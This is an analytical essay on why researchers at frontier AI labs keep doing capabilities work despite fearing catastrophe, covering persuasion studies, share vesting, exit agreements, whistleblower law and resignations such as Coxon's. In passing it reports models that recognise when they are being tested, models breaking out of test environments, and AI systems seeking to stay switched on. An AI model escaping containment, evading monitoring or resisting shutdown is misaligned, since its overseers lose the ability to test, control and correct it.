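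The researchers were split on both arguments, but five or six months later, 51 percent said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent (about 14 people) said they had done something new at work because of it. Those percentages are high for one conversation, but the researchers were judging the effect on themselves, there was no comparison group, and "something new" could be as small as reading a paper.

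Some researchers objected that testing would catch any problems before release, or that developers would solve alignment in the normal course of their work. Many assumed companies or governments were already dealing with it. Of 55 people who discussed working on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. Most of the others thought it wasn't their problem or that they had the wrong skills.

A doctoral student who talked about AI safety with between 100 and 200 academics, mainly other doctoral students, was fairly encouraged by the conversations. Most people were curious. They preferred technical discussion to talk of extinction, which could sound like a bid for attention, and they responded better when the student explained why some people worry than when the student tried to persuade them. Undergraduates and master's students were the most receptive and professors the most dismissive, although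 the student had spoken to only a few professors. Professors' status depends more on their current research. They have also lived through several waves of hype about AI, which is a good reason for doubt.

These are the impressions of one enthusiastic student, who nonetheless acknowledged that a single conversation rarely changed anyone's life. The student also reported that some people wanted credit for working on safety, so they found reasons to think their existing research already counted. This could easily happen at a lab, where the line between safety and capabilities is blurred enough for a worried researcher to rename a project instead of dropping it.

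### Do written arguments work?

The same interviewer and a colleague later asked 28 conference authors to rate several introductions to AI safety. The authors preferred material by machine learning researchers, especially a series by Jacob Steinhardt on how AI systems change as they grow. They gave low ratings to some of the essays that people in AI safety admire most, including one by Carlsmith, and complained of speculation, philosophy and too much emphasis on fear.

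The results show what researchers liked, which may differ from what would persuade them. One reader of the results pointed out that Steinhardt's series barely mentions alignment and makes no explicit claim about extinction. A researcher could agree with all of it without changing their work.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) came closer to measuring persuasion. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly conference authors, and 111 replied. They rated nine statements about AI, read one of four short passages assigned at random, and then rated the statements again. Three of the passages were warnings, including a vivid scenario of the near future, and the fourth was an ordinary news article that didn't mention extinction.

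Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the change was not statistically significant, and the vivid scenario did about as well as the news article. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per passage, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect. Five minutes of reading would probably not change many experts' minds anyway.

Field found that experts fell into two clusters, those who saw AI as a tool that people can control and those who saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control. Those who saw it as a tool tended to know less about safety research. Only 21 percent of respondents knew a fair amount about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research.

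That may be right, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about the subject. The correlations were also weak. Knowledge of instrumental convergence accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in whether people thought the risks were overstated. About ten respondents were safety researchers, who know the jargon and worry a lot, and they may account for much of the pattern.

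People who already know the arguments seem harder to move. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard on why advanced AI could kill everyone, followed by a discussion that included counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the audience's estimates of the risk before and afterwards:

| How much they had heard about the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
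|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The bottom row covers only ten people, two of whom changed their answer. The audience had chosen to attend, some may have felt pressure to agree, and Soares, who gave the talk, also co-wrote the paper. Still, lab employees probably resemble the people in the lower half of the table more than those in the upper half. Another talk about why AI is dangerous might persuade some of them, but most have presumably heard the arguments before.

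### How Bengio, Hinton and Coxon changed their minds

Bengio writes in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that by the end of 2019 he had read a draft of *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book about losing control of AI. He understood the argument but carried on working for years. He still felt good about his research because he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away.

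ChatGPT gradually changed Bengio's mind. He first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than he had expected to be. GPT-4 then reasoned better still, probably without any fundamental change in design. He had also spent more than two years on a method that might supply the kind of reasoning these models lacked. He cut his estimate to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence. After reading more about AI safety, he concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. According to TIME, he took all winter and much of the spring to adjust.

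So the argument mattered to him only once he thought the danger might be close. This fits the 2022 interviews, in which the researchers who found the arguments for risk convincing usually expected human-level AI to arrive at some point. Studies like Field's may therefore underestimate the effect of written arguments, because someone unmoved by a book today might remember it when a new model surprises them.

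In his open letter of October 2026, Bengio writes that he played down his colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. His earlier account puts more weight on an honest mistake about how soon human-level AI would arrive. Both explanations may be true, but people often reinterpret their past after changing their minds, so the account written closer to the event is probably better evidence.

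Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, had gone public shortly before Bengio. He left Google in the spring of 2023, aged 75, to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer did. He was also alarmed for a technical reason that Bengio found persuasive. Computers can share what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster than people, who exchange about 39 bits a second when they talk, so a machine that learned no better than a person would soon know far more. Hinton told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with the usual excuse that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't.

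Unlike either of them, Coxon was a typical lab employee. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026) gives part of his story while summarising *New York Magazine*'s interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. At first the job felt to Coxon much like any other mathematical research, and he thought he could leave the philosophy and strategy to others. Before he left the company, he looked at what it expected of its next model and realised that he might be afraid of that model or its successor.

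Most of the eight changed their minds mainly because they lost trust in the companies. They had known about the risks all along, and some had joined because of them. Employees described leaders who listened carefully, promised changes and then didn't make them. This account is a second-hand summary of a few people's stories, and some of them had left over other issues, such as military contracts. But it suggests that evidence about how a company behaves may persuade its worried staff more than further evidence about AI would.

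### Why didn't everyone change their mind?

The whole field saw ChatGPT, but most researchers did not change their minds as Bengio did. Field notes that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, still put the chance of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero. In AI Impacts' surveys, researchers' forecast of when machines would outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, but their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe stayed at 5 percent. The comparison is rough because the surveys covered different sets of conferences, but surprising progress seems to change people's timelines more reliably than their view of the danger.

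Frightening incidents may also help change researchers' minds, though the evidence is thinner. Lambert (2026, *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*) thinks the break-in at Hugging Face and AI's breakthroughs in mathematics had made AI seem higher-stakes to the public before Coxon resigned. But Bengio, Hinton and Coxon all describe alarm at what models could do, or soon would, rather than at a particular accident.

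Respected colleagues probably matter as well. Bengio cites Hinton's reasoning, and the 28 conference authors preferred to hear from people in their own field. Someone suggested repeating that study with the writers' names swapped, to find out how much of the effect came from their reputations. It was a good idea, but no one seems to have done it.

Distance from the work might make it easier to think clearly about it, as Zarkesh found after leaving Anthropic. It is equally possible that people leave because they already have doubts, and a few personal stories can't show whether the doubts or the distance came first. These stories also omit people who thought just as hard and decided their work was fine.

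### Motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning means reaching a conclusion partly because one wants it to be true. People who reason this way tend to examine unwelcome evidence harder than welcome evidence, and seldom ignore evidence altogether. The psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez showed this in 1992 with a fake saliva test for an enzyme deficiency. The test strip never changed colour. Students who thought this was bad news took longer to accept the result than students who thought it was good news, and were more likely to retest themselves.

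Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with one another or with one's own behaviour. Someone who feels it can change what they do, but changing a belief is often easier. In a famous experiment from 1959, Leon Festinger and a colleague gave students an hour of very dull tasks and then paid them to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Students who received $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than students who received $20. Festinger's explanation was that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, while the others had to find a different justification and came to believe some of what they had said. (By this logic, a very high salary might even make it easier to admit that one's work is harmful.)

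Tests of the theory have since had mixed results. In 2024, 39 laboratories repeated a related experiment in which nearly 4,900 people wrote essays against their own opinions. Writing the essays shifted their opinions, but whether they felt free to refuse made no difference, although the theory predicts that it should.

This might apply to capabilities staff. Most people want to think they are good and their work is useful, as Bengio wrote in 2023, so it is painful to consider that the work might be very destructive. A researcher might demand rigorous proof that a project is dangerous but accept a rough argument that the employer's lead makes everyone safer.

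But critics of the labs have motives too. Someone who gave up a career to leave a lab has a motive to believe that leaving was right, and a campaigner who has spent years warning of disaster would find it awkward to be wrong. Bengio admitted this in 2023 and asked people on both sides, including himself, to examine what lay behind their certainty.

Lambert suspects that lab employees are biased in the opposite direction, which would mean that working at a lab makes people more afraid than they should be. He finds many of them out of touch, especially at Anthropic, and says they work with "a religious energy". Many researchers bet on AI early and were repeatedly right, so they may now expect too much from recursive self-improvement. He thinks they underrate human bottlenecks and the uneven abilities of current models, and he considers extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing.

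Disagreement alone therefore isn't evidence of bias. LeCun and Hinton can't both be right about the risk, but either could have reached his view honestly. A belief that suits someone may also be true. A more useful check is whether the person would accept equally strong evidence for the opposite conclusion. A capabilities researcher could write down what a rival company would have to do before they trusted it to lead, then check whether their own employer has done it.

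### Asking, scolding and fasting

Bengio addressed his letter to the researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. He starts by admitting his own mistake, grants that there are real reasons to stay and says that he isn't passing judgement. At first he asks them only to reflect honestly on whether they want to be part of what the labs are doing, but by the end he tells anyone who truly prioritises safety that it is time to leave. Someone who cares about safety and has decided to stay could fairly take that as a judgement.

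The letter suggests LawZero as a place people could go. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work. Including this suggestion was probably sensible, because the doctoral student had found that academics who accepted the case for AI safety soon asked how they could contribute. Two months after the letter, nobody seems to have publicly given it as a reason for leaving a lab.

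Elmore took the opposite approach in 2025. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, she told lab employees that they were deluded, compared them to a supervillain's henchmen and ordered them to "wake up and quit." Owen Cotton-Barratt objected in a comment that she was mostly pushing people towards a conclusion rather than giving them information to reach their own. But he thought the henchman comparison could help some people notice things they might otherwise overlook.

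Judging by readers' votes, the tone seems to have hurt her case. Her post has a score of 2 and Cotton-Barratt's objection has 52. The calmer comment about how money and prestige affect judgment, which makes much the same point as hers, has 41. But most voters probably didn't work at labs, and some will have objected to her conclusion rather than her tone. Elmore said in the comments that she cares most about how society sees AI development, and blunt language may do more to rouse the public than to persuade an employee.

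Hunger strikers also asked staff to act in September 2025. Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office on September 1, calling on its managers, directors and employees to stop at once. SF Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) describes him telling another protester the biblical story of Sodom, which God would have spared for the sake of ten righteous people, and wondering whether Anthropic had ten people of integrity. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began a strike outside Google DeepMind in London, where Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi asked only that DeepMind agree to halt if the other companies did. After fainting, he ended his strike on the advice of two doctors.

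Two weeks into Reichstadter's strike, Anthropic had not responded publicly. Trazzi (2026), in *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race*, says his own protest had internal support from DeepMind employees, but he doesn't say how many or what they did. Sympathizing with a protester is also much less than stopping work, particularly when the protester is asking for a promise from the company. One critic thought a hunger strike mainly makes its target look like a villain, which may not persuade employees who like and trust their bosses.

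An essay from the think tank Brookings argues for appealing to staff anyway, because employees hear more criticism than their leaders, have less ego at stake in changing their minds and have less incentive to maximise the share price. This fits the doctoral student's experience with students and professors. But Marks has said that senior people at Anthropic are more worried than junior staff, so even if junior staff are easier to persuade, they haven't necessarily changed their views more.

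### From worry to stopping

Much of this evidence is about people becoming worried, and far less of it is about anyone changing their work. The three best-known cases of people who did change their work differ in what each person had to give up. Bengio shifted his research to reducing the risks of AI, but he was a university professor and could do that without resigning. Hinton left Google at an age when most people have retired. Coxon quit a capabilities job in his twenties, and of the three decisions, only his looks much like the one most lab employees face.

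Researchers can be seriously worried about AI and still work at frontier labs. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at frontier labs and four used to. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and the lab researchers took the idea of explosive progress more seriously than the academics did. The sample probably leans towards people who find the subject important, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. The questions were about forecasts, companies and regulation, so the interviews don't show whether the seven had thought of changing jobs.

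The doctoral student later spoke to more lawmakers, journalists and campaigners, and found them much more receptive than the academics, but guessed that fewer than one in ten had begun to spread the message or made any real change to what they did. That is lower than the 15 percent of researchers who did something new at work after their interviews in 2022, and nobody had asked either group to give up a job.

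## Why do people who accept the risk keep working?

Someone who fears an AI catastrophe may still train the next model because they believe staying is right, for example because they think the world is safer with a careful company in front. They may also stay because they would lose shares, a visa or friends by leaving. A good argument can change the person's belief, but it doesn't reduce what they would lose. Motivated reasoning can also lead people who fear these losses to believe that staying is right.

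### Taking the race as given

Before resigning, Coxon discussed his decision with many colleagues, who broadly agreed with him about the danger. In an interview with Time (Booth, 2026, *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*), he says they kept working out of a kind of fatalism. They had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was keep their heads down and make their own work as safe as possible, even if the whole thing might spin out of control.

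Benton knows many safety researchers at AI companies who feel caught in a similar bind. If they stop, less conscientious people will replace them, but if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

Safety researchers who believe the race will go on at the same speed whoever quits can still find useful work to do. This fatalism is much less helpful to capabilities researchers, because there is no obvious way to make pretraining more efficient safely. It is also a weaker reason to stay than it sounds, since it implies that quitting does little harm. But it removes the main reason to leave, so researchers then decide based on pay, friends and habit.

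In his open letter, Bengio quotes Coxon's remark and replies that everyone at the labs has a choice. He adds that the chief executives don't act as if they believe they have one. But his historical example rather supports the fatalists. In 1946 the United States offered to put the atomic bomb under international control, and the plan collapsed within a year because neither side would leave the race first.

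Not everyone who stays has thought about the risk this much. Coxon said OpenAI had many more people than Anthropic who were there "just for money" or hadn't really considered the stakes, according to The Bhutanese's reprint of *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*.

### What leaving costs in shares

Employees have a large financial incentive to stay. OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across a staff of roughly 4,000, according to Wall Street Journal figures quoted by Fortune (2026). A few enormous packages probably raise that average, but Jin and Rattner, in *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History*, expected compensation to reach 46 percent of OpenAI's revenue that year. In the year before each company went public, stock pay was 15 percent of revenue at Google and 6 percent at Facebook. One estimate from late 2025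 put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year. Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta disputed his description.

Much of this pay comes as shares that vest, or become the employee's own, gradually. Grants commonly vest over four years, with nothing vesting until the employee has worked for a minimum period. At Anthropic that period is six months, according to Axios' *Scoop*, and Coxon left two months too early to receive any.

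Suppose an employee is granted 48,000 shares, which vest at 1,000 a month after the six-month wait. At $83 a share, the price in Anthropic's November 2026 IPO, the whole grant is worth about $4 million before tax.

| Leaves after | Shares kept | Value kept | Value given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0 | $0 | $3.98 million |
| 6 months | 6,000 | $0.50 million | $3.49 million |
| 2 years | 24,000 | $1.99 million | $1.99 million |
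| 4 years | 48,000 | $3.98 million | $0 |

The last column overstates what a person loses by leaving, because most of the amount is payment for work they haven't done yet. Someone who leaves after four months gives up $332,000 in shares for work already done. But staying two more months would bring in $498,000, which is a strong reason to delay the decision until then.

After the first six months, the main cost of leaving is lost future pay, which grows as the share price rises. If the shares were worth $20 when this employee joined, the grant was worth $240,000 a year. At $83, it is worth $996,000 a year for the same job. Another employer who thinks the person is worth $240,000 a year in shares will not match that, and a non-profit has no shares to offer.

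However, money can also make leaving easier. After two years, the employee in the example has nearly $2 million and could live without a salary for a long time. The senior Anthropic staff whom Marks described as the most worried have presumably had the most time to accumulate shares, so few of them can be staying because they need the next pay cheque. Their reasons for staying probably matter more than the financial cost of leaving, although they are also offered more money to stay.

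### Why a worried employee might accept shares

Carlsmith thought about this conflict of interest when he joined Anthropic. An employee with shares loses money whenever the company puts safety ahead of commercial success, and could lose a fortune if it dropped out of the race. This could bias the employee's judgement or give them a reason to act against it. Carlsmith accepted that refusing shares would largely solve the problem, but planned to take them anyway, at least for now.

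Some of his reasons were personal. Money would give him security, help his family and perhaps let him raise children. It would also let him choose later jobs freely and pay for his own projects. He hoped to limit the money's effect on his judgement by living so that he would still be comfortable if he quit or the shares fell, and he did not rule out giving up the shares later.

He also thought that many people who share his concerns should be glad that some Anthropic staff kept their shares, depending on how much those staff give away and to whom. The company strengthens this argument by matching donations. An employee who had pledged half of their own shares to charity explained in 2025 that the company adds three dollars for each dollar that relatively early staff give, on up to half of their equity, and one dollar for each dollar that later staff give, on up to a quarter.

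If the employee in the example qualifies for the better terms and donates half of one year's shares, worth $498,000, the match raises the donation to nearly $2 million. If a very good health charity saves a life for about $5,000, that donation would save roughly 400 lives, or about 100 on the less generous terms. In the harmful case in the earlier table, a year of one researcher's work caused about 1,600 expected deaths, so even the larger donation would have to do four times as much good per dollar to make up for it. A donor who gives to AI safety may well believe the money does much more good than this, but then the argument that donations offset the harm depends on that belief.

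An employee who expects dangerous AI within a few years also can't wait ten to give the money away, and one critic saw little point in being a rich philanthropist if the world ends first. According to the employee who had made the pledge, staff who could sell some shares often used the proceeds to buy more through their stock options. This could greatly increase their eventual donations if the company does well and there is still time to give.

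Another Anthropic employee doubted that owning shares affects their decisions much, and could hardly remember thinking about the shares when arguing internally for something expensive. The employee accepted that people don't notice everything that influences them, but thought that colleagues, status and the pleasure of having inside knowledge were far stronger influences.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

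Under ordinary vesting, employees who leave early lose their unvested shares. Until May 2024, OpenAI also asked departing staff to sign a promise never to disparage the company or reveal that the promise existed. Those who refused could lose shares that had already vested. For the employee in the example, who leaves after two years, refusing to sign would have put the $1.99 million in the "kept" column at risk.

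When the practice became public, Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares, but the threat could keep people quiet without being carried out. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that April, refused to sign even though he expected it to cost him about 85 percent of his family's wealth. Few people would do the same, and those who signed couldn't disclose that they had.

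The following month, 11 current and former OpenAI researchers and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". It asked AI companies to adopt four principles to protect whistleblowers and critics, as VentureBeat reported. The boldest would stop companies from retaliating against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. About half of the signers stayed anonymous, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), so even at the height of the outcry many thought it was too risky to sign their names.

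### The firings of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety team. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the evaluator OpenAI had asked to audit the incident.

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that each of the three gave a different account of why they were fired. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job, but would not put this in writing. A security guard took his badge and walked him out. Wang, a programme manager, said OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff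 never acted on her request to remove it.

Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models easy to monitor. In a joint letter, the researchers say Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, the researchers also deny leaking concerns about the Astra model to a news site and say the firings have made remaining staff afraid to speak.

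OpenAI gave few details in its reply, but said an internal investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed. It also said that it does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) adds that the company praised the three researchers for being willing to challenge ideas and said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. OpenAI told Fortune that there had been a pattern of misconduct, but did not link this to METR or Hugging Face.

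Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and it may have good legal reasons not to publish the evidence. But if it stays silent, a colleague who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it. The safest course for that colleague is to say less to evaluators and keep criticism out of writing.

Wang also said they weren't the first people OpenAI had pushed out in suspicious circumstances. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher. According to his account, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI #8*, he had annoyed managers by sending the board a memo about weak security, and the company later fired him for sharing a planning document with three outside researchers. He thought he had removed everything sensitive from it. OpenAI disputed much of his story too.

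All four worked on safety, and none had refused to do their work. Their cases suggest that passing information to outsiders is risky, but they are weak evidence of how a lab would treat a pretraining engineer who asked for a different project.

### What the law protects

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, prohibits labs from punishing certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or who report that the lab has broken the law. The employee needs reasonable cause for the belief and can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company who has the power to address the problem. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

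The law defines a catastrophic risk roughly as one where a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Such incidents include a model helping with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. This threshold is much lower than human extinction, so a worried employee would not have to prove that a model could cause extinction.

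The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so most people who design training runs probably don't qualify. The list of people to whom an employee can report also doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators, so this part of the law probably wouldn't help Korbak even if his account is entirely right.

Older California law protects more people, but only in narrower circumstances. Any employee can report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, or refuse to take part in one. But training a larger model is legal, and most American workers can be dismissed for any reason the law doesn't forbid. An engineer who refuses to work on a training run because they think the race is reckless is objecting to a lawful business decision, and can usually be fired for it. This limit is understandable, because a company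 couldn't function if everyone who thought its strategy was dangerous could refuse their work and keep their job.

Federal securities law protects staff of publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, and since November that has included Anthropic's staff. An employee there who believed the company had misled investors about the safety of its models could use this protection. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would go further and protect AI workers in any role who report a failure to respond to a serious danger. But it also refers to a "substantial and specific" danger, and general alarm about where the industry is heading would probably not be specific enough.

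### Friends, status, visas and interesting work

People who have worked at the labs mention social pressures surprisingly often. The Anthropic employee who played down the effect of shares listed other pressures, including a stable, high-status job and the fear of hurting people's feelings. These make it harder to leave, but they also affect what a person believes, so they are hard to separate from the person's reasons for staying. A researcher whose friends all think the work is defensible would have to disappoint them by leaving, and would also have to trust their own judgement over everyone else's.

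The appeal of the work itself may be the most underrated reason people stay. Bengio, who had no lab shares at stake, says motivated reasoning let him keep doing work he loved. When asked about the dangers of his research, Hinton used to paraphrase Robert Oppenheimer's remark that when something is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it. Frontier labs have the largest computers and many of the best colleagues in the field. An engineer who leaves the field gives up both, and other employers can't easily replace them.

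Some foreign staff could lose their right to stay in the country if they quit. In the United States, a worker on an H-1B visa, the usual one for skilled jobs, generally has up to 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor, change status or leave. Resigning without another job is therefore much riskier for them than for an American colleague. Labs employ many people from abroad, but there are no public figures on how many stay for this reason.

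### Which obstacles could be removed?

OpenAI has already abandoned its exit agreements under public pressure. Jin and Rattner report that it later told staff it would end its six-month wait for shares. That second change was probably meant to attract recruits, but it also means that a new employee with doubts no longer has to stay until a particular date to receive shares.

Paying staff in cash would go further. Carlsmith considered several versions, including paying everyone at a lab in cash and paying only safety staff in cash, at the same total value. He was less keen on expecting safety staff to take voluntary pay cuts, because this would push people who care about both safety and money towards capabilities jobs. No frontier lab is known to have adopted any of these. Cash would make employees' judgement more independent of the share price, but they would still lose a very large salary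 by leaving. Altman, the best-known person without shares, is also a discouraging example. He had none in OpenAI as of February 2026, according to Fortune, and drew a salary of $76,000, yet OpenAI was racing as hard as any other lab.

Funded jobs elsewhere would help people who want to keep doing research. LawZero is the clearest attempt, and Bengio says it plans to raise billions beyond the money from Canada and Germany. Outside evaluators also hire from the labs. Matching lab pay would be very expensive, since replacing only the shares of 100 people like the one in the example would cost about $100 million a year. The labs would fill many of the vacancies, and some people might take capabilities jobs just to be paid to leave. A $200,000 grant to cover a year between jobs would cost $20 million for the same 100 people, and it would help junior staff and visa holders more if it came with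 a sponsored post. Nobody appears to have announced such a fund for capabilities staff.

Legislators could extend SB 53's protection to everyone at a frontier lab and allow reports to accredited evaluators. This would be cheap and make it safer to reveal a danger, but it wouldn't protect someone who refuses lawful work.

Of the obstacles to stopping capabilities work, having to leave the company may be the easiest to avoid. A capabilities researcher who moves to safety work at the same company normally keeps their shares, visa, salary and friends. Anthropic's recent transfers show that this is possible at one lab at least. If a worried researcher turns down such an offer, money and immigration rules do little to explain why. The researcher probably enjoys capabilities work too much to give it up, or doesn't believe it does harm.

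## Who has quit over safety, and what happened next?

A few people have left frontier labs and said publicly that safety was the reason. Most of them worked on safety, but Jacob Coxon did capabilities work.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, 27, announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X on the evening of Tuesday, September 8, 2026. (Nolan mistakenly gives the day as Monday.) He had done pretraining research for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He had been at Anthropic for four months, so none of his shares there had vested, but he told Axios that he still owned shares in OpenAI.

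In that interview Coxon gave two main reasons. The first was that models were getting harder to monitor and now routinely recognised when someone was testing them. The second was that the companies were under pressure to win. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he expected any company under that pressure to cut corners in its oversight. He also thought that excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at Anthropic justify pushing on.

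He therefore resigned over a near-term forecast. He told the Wall Street Journal that events could slip beyond human control by the end of 2027, and that people inside the labs now talked about "crunch time" and the "endgame", according to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*. In a post quoted in paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), he objected that nobody should launch that endgame "from a private company's Slack."

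Coxon left the AI industry, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), but he didn't tell other researchers to do the same. He asked whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system without rigorously understanding its mind. He also asked whether they should keep their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions", which they could do without stopping capabilities work.

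### Six people who left

Coxon's is one of six well-known cases since 2024:

| Person | Left | Work | Main reason given | What they did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | Forecasting and governance | Lost confidence that OpenAI would handle AGI responsibly | Started a non-profit, the AI Futures Project |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety | Safety had come second to products | Joined Anthropic to work on safety |
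| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Safety | Pressure to set aside values, in a world facing many crises | Planned to write, study poetry and coach |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic, August 2026 | Safety | Outsiders can't see what the labs are doing | Joined METR, the outside evaluator |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Capabilities | A reckless race to self-improving AI | Left the industry |
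| David Robinson | OpenAI, by October 2026 | Safety reports | A "broken" culture | Unclear |

Only one of the six did capabilities work. Only Leike is known to have joined a rival lab, where he continued doing safety work. Coxon and Sharma left AI development entirely, and Kokotajlo and Benton went to organisations that don't train frontier models.

Researchers' reasons for quitting vary more than the headlines suggest. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) presents Sharma's departure as a protest about AI risk. Sharma, writing as mrinank in *Why I Left Anthropic*, said that the peril came from a series of connected crises as well as from AI. He praised Anthropic's willingness to make difficult decisions and said he had achieved what he wanted there, including putting defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism into use. He also said he had seen how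 hard it was for people, including himself, to let their values govern their actions. He wrote little about whether capabilities researchers should stop their work.

Six cases are too few to support a percentage, and they leave out everyone who left without speaking publicly. A pretraining engineer who resigns over safety but tells only a manager won't appear in any list. Safety staff have more contact with journalists and campaigners, and their next employer may admire them for speaking out, so capabilities staff may well leave quietly more often.

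Longer lists exist, but the cases they add have problems too. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) includes Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who resigned in May 2024 amid disputes about safety. Sutskever had done as much as almost anyone to advance capabilities. But when he left, he said he was confident OpenAI would build safe AGI, and within weeks he had founded Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only goal is to build safe superintelligence.

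Anthropic's founders may be the most important case. Several of them did capabilities work at OpenAI, left partly over safety and set up a competitor in 2021. If Zarkesh is right that Anthropic has sped up the race, the exit over safety that took the most capabilities researchers out of a lab also did the most to accelerate AI, so where people go next can matter more than the fact that they left.

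### Did the labs slow down?

Anthropic lost one pretraining researcher when Coxon resigned. In the invented example, a year of such a researcher's work advances the frontier by about ten and a half minutes, after allowing for replaceability. Nobody outside the company, and perhaps nobody inside it, could detect a delay that small.

Neither company visibly changed course in the days that followed. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, as Nolan reported. Both companies had already paused some of their work that summer, but they did so because their models had broken out of test environments.

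Anthropic did delay its next pretraining run, but it announced the delay twelve weeks after Coxon left, when Amodei had plenty of other reasons to act. Lifland estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by two or three days. Still, if Coxon's resignation raised the chance of the delay by even one percentage point, it pushed those capabilities back by about 36 minutes in expectation, which is more than three years of Coxon's pretraining work would have brought them forward.

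The earlier resignations had mixed results. Days after Leike and Sutskever left OpenAI, the company dissolved the team they had co-led on controlling superintelligence and moved its members to other groups. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in the same month that Sharma left. Neither event shows that resigning caused the change, but a lab doesn't necessarily become more careful when a safety researcher resigns.

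Kokotajlo's departure is the most likely to have changed a company's behaviour, since OpenAI dropped its exit agreements soon after his refusal to sign one became public. But OpenAI gave up very little by dropping them, whereas Coxon objected to the company's main activity.

### Did anyone follow Coxon?

No capabilities researcher appears to have publicly followed Coxon out of a lab. Benton left before Coxon did, writing on September 11 that he had left two weeks earlier. He had planned to explain his decision at some point, and Coxon's resignation prompted him to do so that week. Lichtenberg and paddo are therefore wrong to describe him as an Anthropic researcher backing Coxon from inside. Robinson left OpenAI within about a month of Coxon's announcement, but nothing connects the two, and he complained specifically about OpenAI's culture.

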